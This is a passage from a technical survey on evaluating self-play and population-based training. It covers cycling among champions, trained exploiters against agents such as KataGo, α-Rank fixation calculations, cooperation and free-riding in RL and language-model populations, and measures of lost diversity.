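The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to train two leagues independently and play the main agents of one against those of the other. If newer agents still beat older ones from the other league, their improvement is general. If they don't do so consistently, much of the hierarchy within each league came from practice against particular predecessors. AlphaStar's main agents did improve against 17 held-out strategies, which is a partial test of this kind, but those strategies came from a list that DeepMind had chosen by hand.

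### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past opponents directly and counted the loops. Their agents are programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. Each warrior tries to make the others crash, and can overwrite any part of the memory, including the other warriors' code.

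Each run starts with one human-written warrior. In every round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones to find a program that does well against the champions of the last K rounds. The best becomes the next champion, and earlier champions never change. A warrior faces only the previous champion when K = 1, much as in self-play, and every earlier champion when K = 10, the largest setting.

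A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over its duration, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving and by eliminating its rivals early.

Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior competes only with the one already in its cell, so a weak but unusual warrior can survive and lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

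They ran the procedure from 96 different starting warriors and counted every loop in which champion a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of loops by 77 per cent. This agrees with AlphaStar's forgetting experiment, although the game is very different and a language model does the mutating instead of gradient descent. The loops did not disappear, perhaps because a warrior has to do well against all its opponents in a single battle and need not beat each one separately. The count sets no minimum winning margin, so it may include loops that rest on narrow wins.

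A population can cycle and still improve, like a path that spirals up the spinning top. Kumar and colleagues measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 unfamiliar human-written warriors that it beats or ties with. Average generality rose over the rounds for every value of K, including K = 1. In a separate test, training against a single fixed opponent produced much more specialised warriors. Each warrior trained for one round against one of 294 human programs. Together, the warriors could beat or tie with 96 per cent of those programs, but the average warrior managed only 28 per cent.

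The independent runs also became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the unfamiliar opponents, and the variation in these scores between runs shrank over the rounds. Within each run, the scores also changed more and more slowly. Some slowing is expected when warriors face all earlier champions, because each new champion is then a smaller fraction of the opposition. That does not explain why runs with different starting points became more alike. If each run had only been cycling, the runs would have been at different points of their cycles, and there would be no reason for the variation between them to fall.

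The source code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues used a text-embedding model to turn each program into a list of numbers, and the variation in these numbers between runs stayed about the same. They compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects, where different genes produce organs that do the same job. Behaviour converged only weakly, and the convergence was visible only in the average over many runs. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

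## Testing for invasion by exploiters

A population that has stopped cycling may still lose to a strategy that none of its members has faced. An evolutionarily stable agent would resist every such strategy. In a symmetric zero-sum game, copies of the agent average 0 against one another, so any opponent that wins more than it loses against the agent proves that the agent is not stable. An opponent that only breaks even also proves this, because it breaks even against copies of itself too, and the second condition for stability then fails. Nobody can try every possible opponent in a game as large as Go, so testers train one to look for weaknesses.

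### Training a fresh opponent

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent, including the amount of search it does before each move.
2. Train a new opponent by reinforcement learning, in games against the frozen agent only.
3. Measure the opponent's win rate in new games, and record how much training it needed.
4. Play the opponent against other agents, to find out whether it is strong in general or only against this one.

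*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that a frozen opponent behaves like a fixed part of the environment, so finding the best reply to it becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. An exploiter trained this way can't do better than the best reply, so its result is a lower bound on the frozen opponent's exploitability. If the exploiter wins 80 per cent of its games, the best possible exploiter would win at least 80 per cent.

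In small games, testers can compare this bound with the exact value. Timbers and colleagues trained neural networks as exploiters in Liar's Dice and in Leduc poker, which uses only six cards. The networks won 86 to 97 per cent of what the best possible opponent would have won.

The bound can also be far too low. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess agent, their exploiter beat a version saved after 50,000 batches of training. It never won a game against versions saved after 100,000 or more, so it had no wins to learn from. Yet even the finished agent could not beat the standard chess program Stockfish above its level 5 setting, so the attacks may have failed mainly because of the exploiter's own limits.

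The result has to include how much training the exploiter needed, because exploitability alone doesn't distinguish a strong chess player with one hidden weakness from a player that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, but finding the hidden weakness takes far more training.

A high rating cannot replace the test, because it averages results against opponents that were not built to exploit this agent. A good record against strong opponents has the same limitation. Timbers and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on Leduc poker and played it against CFR+, a program whose play is very close to the equilibrium. CFR+ won 0.72 chips per game, only 30 per cent of what the best possible opponent would have won. Equilibrium play protects a player from losing, but it isn't adjusted to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

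*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute than training an exploiter. It searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, and it works with any kind of agent. To invade successfully, an opponent would still have to steer the game into one of these situations.

### Beating, spreading and taking over

"Invasion" can mean that a newcomer beats the residents, that its share of the population grows, or that it replaces everyone else. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a newcomer can meet one of these definitions but not another. It gives win rates in per cent for a main agent, two ordinary agents and an exploiter trained against the main agent.

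| | against Main | against A | against B | against Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | – | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| A | 25 | – | 50 | 75 |
| B | 25 | 50 | – | 75 |
| Exploiter | 75 | 25 | 25 | – |

The exploiter clearly beats the main agent, but whether it spreads depends on which other agents are present. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the exploiter gains 0.5 per game against Main and loses 0.5 per game against A or B, while the population averages 0. A rare exploiter therefore spreads only if main agents make up more than half the population. Even then, a single exploiter may die out by chance before it leaves many copies.

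Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, calculate how often a newcomer takes over. They imagine a population of m members. At each step, a program picks two members at random, and the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + exp(α(f₁ − f₂))),

where f₁ and f₂ are their payoffs and α sets the strength of selection. Mutations are so rare that each new type either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Let Δ be the mutant's payoff minus the resident's when the two play each other. The probability that a single mutant takes over is then

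ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero.

In a population of 50, a neutral mutant takes over 2 per cent of the time. If αΔ is −0.1, the probability falls to about 0.07 per cent. If αΔ is 0.1, it rises to 0.0952/0.9933, or about 9.6 per cent. That is nearly five times the neutral probability, but the mutant still dies out about nine times in ten, so one failed invasion in a small population is weak evidence that the residents are stable.

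α-Rank then follows the population from one takeover to the next. Each mutant is equally likely to be any of the other types, so the fixation probabilities determine how often the population moves from one type to another. These rates determine the share of time that each type fills the population over a long run, and α-Rank uses that share as the type's score.

In the invented table, the winner of every decisive pairing has a win rate of 75 per cent, so its Δ is 0.5. With α at 0.2 and 50 members, αΔ is 0.1 for the winner and −0.1 for the loser, and the probabilities above apply.

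| | Average win rate | Time without the exploiter | Time with the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 58% | 98.5% | 40% |
| A | 50% | 0.7% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Exploiter | 42% | – | 20% |

Without the exploiter, Main holds the population almost permanently. With it, Main lasts about 31 mutations on average before another type, nearly always the exploiter, replaces it. A or B then replaces the exploiter, and Main replaces A or B. Although the exploiter has the worst average win rate of the four, it ends Main's dominance and allows the mediocre A and B to return. A fifth agent with a 75 per cent win rate against each of the four would hold the population 97 per cent of the time.

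### Limits of α-Rank

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing, at which point the size of each advantage hardly matters. In their example, a Rock Paper Scissors game with unequal payoffs, the equilibrium plays the three throws with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each throw a third when α is high enough. An exploiter that wins 51 per cent of its games can then score the same as one that wins 99 per cent, so a tester should report the win rate beside the score.

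The formula also leaves out payoffs from games between two mutants or two residents. This doesn't affect the result in a symmetric zero-sum game, because games between members of the same type average 0 and a mutant's advantage over a single resident type stays the same however common the mutant becomes. In other games, it can change the result. With only Hawks and Mice, this version of α-Rank predicts that Hawks will take over, whereas under the replicator equation they level off at about 57 per cent of the population.

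Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to 56 versions of AlphaZero saved while it learned chess. α-Rank assigned 39 per cent of the time to the final version and 5 per cent to a version saved 86 per cent of the way through training, more than it assigned to several later versions. Among the ten football teams of Liu and colleagues, the three in the equilibrium mixture received 75 per cent between them. Neither table included an opponent trained to exploit the others, so these scores, like ratings, describe strength only within the group. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) uses α-Rank to choose among styles of play for agents that cooperate to colour a graph.

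### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known use of a trained exploiter is against KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked what was then the strongest KataGo network. Their exploiters could query the network but not see its weights. To avoid the problem that stopped the chess attack, the researchers first trained each exploiter against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. They then increased KataGo's search, which Go programmers measure in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

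Their first exploiter used a quirk of the scoring rules for computer Go by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar scoring weakness in their Go agent. They later won 90 per cent of games against an agent without search and 65 per cent against one using 800 visits of search.

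Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a second. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Second exploiter's win rate | Games |
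|---|---|---|
| None, early passing forbidden | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, early passing forbidden | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already well above the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. The attack used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training.

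The exploiter beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, but adding one trained exploiter can change how transitive a game appears. In a payoff table with only these three players, the Nash equilibrium gives each a positive probability, so Nash clustering would place the amateur in the top cluster with KataGo.

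People can exploit the same weakness. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the exploiter's games and then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later repeated the attack against several rival programs. By contrast, the exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

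### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old exploiter won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the new networks, after which it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

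*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new exploiters against each defended program. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, and the exploiter then trained against the improved defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

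| Defended program | Search per move | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last exploiter of the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained exploiter | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate exploiter | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

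*Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research group FAR.AI, adds that the exploiter of the December 2023 network won 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched deeply, but none stopped every new exploiter. One exploiter also won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by using a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the network to give away two stones for nothing, which led to a larger loss.

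The nine rounds also show why progress within one series of opponents is poor evidence of stability. With some search, each defender usually beat the exploiter it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The exploiters also worked well against earlier defenders. These matches alone suggest steady improvement with little forgetting. But the separately trained exploiter, which had never met the first eight improved defenders, beat the final one after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train that defender.

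The exploiters in the series all used versions of the ring attack, with differences that hardly matter to a human. Each started from its predecessor's weights, which probably kept the attacks alike. Tseng and colleagues did not try resets like those of AlphaStar's main exploiters. Finding attacks already took 18 times as much computing as defence.

The vision transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that plays only an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may never explore the positions it misjudges. This is an argument by elimination, and the cause could also lie in neural networks more generally. The defended agents had trained on many ring positions but still failed to learn a general rule that amateurs pick up quickly.

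The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't show whether later networks have the same weakness. In late 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used the original attack on KataGo as a leading example of a trained exploiter.

### OpenAI Five

Human players found weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2 that beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It had trained mainly by self-play, with about a fifth of its games against past versions. Later that month, OpenAI let the public play against it online for four days, and the program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Because it lost so rarely, repeated wins suggest that a team had learned to exploit a weakness, although a team that played very many games could have won twice by luck.

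A program can win 99.4 per cent of its games against the public and still lose repeatedly to the same strategy. Most teams had little time to study the program, and an average over all teams obscures the few that found such a strategy.

### Whether populations are harder to exploit

KataGo and OpenAI Five were not originally trained against exploiters, so their defeats don't show how league-trained agents would have done. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that populations may be more robust. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this on two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained one agent against n opponents, gave each opponent as much training as the agent, then froze the agent and trained new exploiters against it. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. The paper describes no copy step, so despite its title it tests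 the effect of varied opponents, not selection.

In Laser Tag, where two players try to hit each other with light beams on a grid, the agents trained for 25 million steps. An exploiter overtook the average self-play agent in under 15 million steps, and needed almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents. But training the 80 opponents as well as the agent takes 81 times as much training as self-play, so the exploiter's training fell from nearly 60 per cent of the defender's total to under 2 per cent.

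The advantage also depended on how long the exploiters trained. Exploiters that trained for up to 50 million steps eventually overtook the population-trained agents on average, while their results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think training against self-play agents may be less stable. Individual self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to exploit. A tester should therefore attack several agents from each method, as Czempin and Gleave did with five agents and three exploiters per agent.

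In Simple Push, one player has to work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching the other player. Training against two opponents was enough to protect the watching player from exploiters that had as much training as it had, and using up to 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. Simple Push probably has only a few broad strategies, so a small population can cover them. This suggests that the number of opponents needed depends more on the variety of strategies in a game than on the game's size, but results from two small games aren't enough to establish that.

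Evidence from full leagues is thinner. The league-trained fighting-game agent lost heavily to a fresh opponent, so league training alone does not guarantee stability. AlphaStar's tests in anonymous online matches and against held-out strategies don't show whether it resists exploiters, because neither let an opponent study the finished agent over many games. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would train the same network by self-play and in a league with equal total computing, freeze both agents, and give fresh exploiters the same budget against each.

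## Testing whether selection favours free-riders

In a zero-sum game, an exploiter can gain only what its opponent loses, but in many other games all the agents can gain by helping one another. Each agent gains more, however, by accepting help without giving any. Evolutionary game theory predicts that selection in such games will favour free-riders if agents meet at random, and cooperators if they meet their own type often enough.

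### Assortment in the donation game

Suppose a cooperator loses 1 point to give its partner 3, while a defector gives nothing. If agents in a large population meet at random, cooperators score 1 point less than defectors on average, however common cooperators are.

Now suppose a fraction r of each agent's meetings is with its own type and the rest are random. Theorists call this assortment. The average payoffs become

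- 3r + 3(1 − r)x − 1 for a cooperator;
- 3(1 − r)x for a defector.

The difference is 3r − 1, so cooperation spreads if r is above 1/3. At r = 0.2 cooperators trail by 0.4, and at r = 0.5 they lead by 0.5. For any benefit b and cost c, cooperation spreads if rb > c. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, in which r measures how closely the partners are related.

Dividing a population into groups can produce assortment. For example, two large groups of equal size might have 90 per cent and 10 per cent cooperators, with members meeting only within their own group. Cooperators earn 1 less than defectors in each group, but across the whole population they average 1.46 and defectors 0.54, because most cooperators are in the group where nearly everyone cooperates. This corresponds to r = 0.64. The cooperators' advantage lasts only as long as the groups stay different, and defectors become more common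 within each group.

A small population makes cooperation harder because an agent cannot meet itself, so each cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. In a single group of 12, this widens the defectors' payoff advantage from 1 to 1 + 3/11, or about 1.27.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested how assortment affected 50 agents trained by PBT. Five agents at a time played one of two games on a grid for 1,000 steps, earning 1 point for each apple they collected.

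In Cleanup, apples grow in a field at a rate that falls as waste builds up in a separate body of water. The game starts with too much waste for any apple to grow. Some agents have to leave the field to clean the water, which earns nothing, while the others eat the apples that result. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents destroy the supply if they pick everything quickly. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, which makes it possible to punish free-riders.

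Each agent learns to play by reinforcement learning, and the copy step passes its learned weights on. In most conditions, the agent also has a reward network, a tiny network that adds a bonus or penalty to the points from apples. The bonus is

u = vᵀ max(0, Wᵀf + b),

where f lists how much each of the five players has earned recently, and the 14 numbers in W, b and v evolve. An agent whose network pays it when others eat can learn to clean. As in Capture the Flag, the copy step ignores these internal rewards and judges an agent only by its real score, here apples minus the cost of fines.

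Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which agents play together. Random matchmaking follows the replicator equation's assumption that opponents are random. Assortative matchmaking ranks agents by their recent cooperation and groups those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking is based on how many steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, agents that scored below their group's average rank as more cooperative, so an agent that is just bad at finding apples also counts as cooperative.

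They also compared two ways of assigning reward networks. An individual network belongs to one agent and evolves with it. A shared network comes from a separate population of reward networks, and all five players in a game use the same one. The program scores the shared network by the five players' total return and each player's own weights by that player's return.

| Matchmaking | Reward network | Total return in Cleanup | Total return in Harvest |
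|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | Individual | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared | As high as assortative | As high as assortative |

The paper plots the other returns as curves without stating their values. In Harvest, the group gets a return of 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible.

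These results match the theory's prediction. With random matchmaking, an agent whose reward network leads it to clean earns less reward than the companions it feeds, so the copy step removes it. With assortative matchmaking, its companions clean too. Wang and colleagues tried only these two degrees of assortment and did not measure r, so their results don't show where the threshold lies. A tester could locate it by mixing random and ranked games in different proportions.

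Assortment without a reward network did not help, which is unexpected from the donation game. In that game, some agents already cooperate and pass the behaviour on exactly. But agents rewarded only for their own apples probably never learned to clean, or lost the habit between copy steps, so selection had no lasting cleaning behaviour to spread.

For the same reason, the zero in the top row is weak evidence about selection. Reinforcement learning alone tends to produce free-riders in such games. The comparison between random and assortative matchmaking with individual networks gives better evidence, because both conditions use the same learning method and copying rule. But matchmaking also changes the partners an agent learns with. A run with assortative matchmaking and no copying would show how much of the high return comes from this change in partners.

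### Selection between groups

The shared reward network corresponds to selection between groups. A network spreads if the groups that use it do well, even though the players inside each group still compete as individuals. Wang and colleagues point out that this differs from the standard case in biology, because players constantly change groups and reward networks. They suggest that a shared network is more like a cultural norm, which can spread independently of any one person's success.

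The donation game suggests why sharing a reward network works. All five players use the same network, so a network that makes one player generous also makes its partners generous, and r is 1 at the level of reward networks. Sharing the network may therefore matter more than scoring it by the group total. When all five players use one network, their average return is a fifth of the total, so ranking networks by either figure gives the same order.

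The comparison with individual networks does not fully isolate the effect of sharing, because a shared network also evolves in a separate population and has to work with many different players. Wang and colleagues did not test separate evolution without sharing, so the contribution of separate evolution is unknown.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two numbers in v shrank almost to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both numbers stayed large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage one another from overpicking. Networks that used the players' expected future rewards instead of recent ones did worse and were less stable.

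### Generations of language models in a donor game

Language models bring many habits of cooperation from their training, whereas reinforcement learning agents start with none. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied selection among 12 language model agents. Each agent starts with 10 units and writes a one-sentence strategy. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so they can't return favours directly.

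The six richest agents survive to the next generation with their strategies. Six new agents replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then writes a modified version. The process runs for ten generations. Unlike a PBT copy, a new agent has no single parent and inherits no weights, and the model determines the changes to the strategy.

Donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. With this information, a strategy of helping only those who have helped others can resist free-riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record. Here b is 2c, so q must exceed 1/2, and donors have some record from the second round onwards. A rise in cooperation would therefore not contradict the prediction about random meetings, which assumes that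 cooperators help everyone.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations for each of three models, all long superseded. Average final resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. They suggest that there is a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

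In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending x units to destroy 2x of theirs. Claude populations became richer on average and Gemini populations much poorer, while GPT-4o populations changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, but Claude agents in only 0.06 per cent, a handful of encounters over all five runs. Punishment this rare can hardly explain Claude's improvement, but the threat of it might, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them. Chance might also explain the improvement, because the runs varied widely.

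### Selection or biased copying

A tester can split the change in average giving from one generation to the next into two parts. Suppose a population gives 50 per cent on average, the surviving half gave 52 per cent, and the new agents that replace the other half give 58 per cent. The next generation then averages 55 per cent. Selection accounts for 2 points of the rise, because the survivors were more generous than the whole population. The other 3 points arise because the new agents are more generous than the survivors whose advice they read.

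Vallinder and Hughes published this kind of detail for the best run of each model. By their measure, selection favoured generosity in six of the ten generations in the Claude run and two in the GPT-4o run. Six is close to the five expected by chance, and they call the effect quite weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Much of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they rewrite advice. The prompt told every agent that the best half would survive, so agents could plan for selection before it happened.

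The control without selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows how large such a bias can be, although the paper's agents solve arithmetic problems and face no social dilemma. In populations of 20, where mutated copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent when wrong answers cost money. When the program chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This second rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but without the control a reader might have credited all the improvement to selection.

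### Newer models with fixed strategies

Recent models start from different levels of cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found the opposite in a ten-round game where six players must fill a shared pool or risk losing their savings. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 20.9 units to 0.3, but Grok 4.20's only from 37.4 to 36.7. The results of a selection experiment that starts with such agents therefore partly reflect their initial tendencies and the wording of the prompt.

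One way to isolate selection is to have a model write strategies in advance and then freeze them. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, did this with four models and three styles of prompt. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. A program then simulated copying among 12 agents, four of each type, until one type took over.

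With no selection, aggressive agents would take over in a third of runs, but they did so in only 2 to 27 per cent, depending on the model and prompt. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, but this is weaker evidence because neutral agents often behaved almost identically to them.

The matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so cooperative strategies could retaliate. Among the strategies GPT-5.4 Mini wrote with the plainest prompt, an aggressive one earned 1.08 per round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative ones playing each other earned 3.00 each. When the program randomly reversed 10 per cent of moves, aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations, probably because accidental defections provoked retaliation. Selection in the experiment favoured cooperators who could retaliate. GPT-5.4 Mini, a successor to the least cooperative model of 2024,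 was the most cooperative of the four.

### Group size and population size

Reciprocity is harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. Each of 512 simulated users could switch to the model and instruction of a user with a higher payoff, and then received a new strategy written by that model under that instruction. The simulation grouped users at random. The table gives results after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled so that 100 is the best possible.

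| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65 | 57 | 91 |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4 | 23 | 15 |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a few groups of four will by chance consist entirely of collective agents. This explanation is doubtful for the public goods game, where a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/n in a group of n, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. Although random groups differ by chance, both types have the same companions on average, so even in groups of four an agent that always contributes earns on average 0.5 less per round than one that never does.

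Players lose less by contributing in small groups, 0.5 rather than 0.97. The strategies can also react to how many players cooperated in the previous round, and each player makes up a larger share of that count in a group of four. Smaller losses and reciprocity could explain the result without group selection. Without any selection, half the users would be collective on average, so selection worked against collective users in two of the three games, even in groups of four.

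Huynh and colleagues varied the size of the whole population. They measured payoffs in groups that mixed two models and used them to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and must contribute 120 between them. If they fall short, there is a probability p that they all lose the units they kept.

Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool 2 units short. If p is 0.5, the sixth player expects to keep 11 units and the others 10. All six would have kept 20 if the sixth had contributed its full share, so its expected payoff is 9 units lower than it could have been, but still higher than the others'. Qwen3-235B often played this way, contributing 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing.

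When the whole population was one group of six, the calculation favoured Qwen at every risk level tested. In a population of 30, an agent also competes with members of groups that reached the target, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its share, led at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. At these risk levels, the lead passed from Qwen to Gemini once the population reached just seven or eight agents. At p = 0.1, Qwen led in the populations of both six and 30. These results held under resampling but not under weak selection. No agents reproduced, so the result is a forecast from measured payoffs.

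A 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, including Vallinder and Hughes, tested group selection among language models directly. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection. This matches the contrast between individual and shared reward networks in Cleanup.

Other studies have changed who meets whom, or what agents know about one another. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted throughout, but its stability depended heavily on the network's shape. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated a society where agents form reputations, and selfish agents did badly in every setting. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*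 (2025), a preliminary study with eight agents, higher punishment costs moved the whole group to cooperative strategies. None of these populations fits the simple donation game, in which agents meet at random and know nothing about their partners, so their cooperation does not contradict the game's prediction that selection favours free-riders.

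## Testing for loss of diversity

The tests for cycling, invasion and free-riding all compare members that behave differently, so they don't work on a population whose members have become alike. Evolutionary game theory predicts that selection and chance tend to make members alike, on a fixed task as well as in games. But a population can lose one kind of variety and keep another, so a tester has to specify which kind to measure.

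### What a population can lose

| Variety in | Measure | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages | Number of initial agents that still have descendants | Log of copy steps |
| Hyperparameter settings | Standard deviation of each setting's logarithm | Every member's settings |
| Behaviours | Average difference between members' action probabilities in the same situations | Saved agents and a fixed list of situations |
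| Strategies in the payoff table | Effective diversity | Results of every member against every other |

Logarithms suit hyperparameters because PBT perturbs them by multiplying. Behaviour can be compared by how often agents choose each action in a given situation. If one agent attacks 70 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and both otherwise retreat, they differ by 30 percentage points. In StarCraft it is simpler to compare which units the agents build. The measurement should cover only current members of the population, unlike PopuLoRA's running count of puzzle structures.

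Effective diversity comes from Balduzzi and colleagues. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, review it together with several later measures. If A_ij is the payoff to agent i against agent j, and p is the equilibrium mixture, it is

Σ p_i p_j max(A_ij, 0),

which measures how decisively the members of the equilibrium beat one another. For Rock, Paper and Scissors it is 1/3. A second copy of Rock leaves it at 1/3, and removing Scissors brings it down to 0, because the equilibrium is then pure Paper. It is also 0 whenever one agent beats all the others, however varied those others are.

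Expected cardinality, another measure in the review, is the average size of a random sample that tends to leave out agents with similar results. It is 1.5 for Rock, Paper and Scissors, but adding a second Rock raises it to 1.67, so testers should remove duplicates before using it.

The four kinds of variety can change independently. For example, one lineage can take over while its behaviour keeps changing. In *Digital Red Queen*, the champions of separate runs became more alike in behaviour but not in source code.

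### Losing lineages by chance

Suppose a PBT population has 20 equally good members whose scores differ only by luck. In each round, the bottom four each copy one of the top four at random. This creates four donor-copy pairs. The four copies also form six pairs among themselves, each with a one in four chance of sharing a donor, which adds 1.5 pairs on average. So about 5.5 of the population's 190 pairs, or 1 in 35, gain a shared ancestor each round, and a pair takes about 35 rounds on average to gain one.

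For the whole population, geneticists use an approximation called the coalescent, which traces lineages backwards in time and assumes that they merge one pair at a time. While k lineages remain, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the average wait for the next merger is 34.5 rounds divided by that number. Adding up the waits from 20 lineages down to one gives

2 × (1 − 1/20) × 34.5 ≈ 66 rounds.

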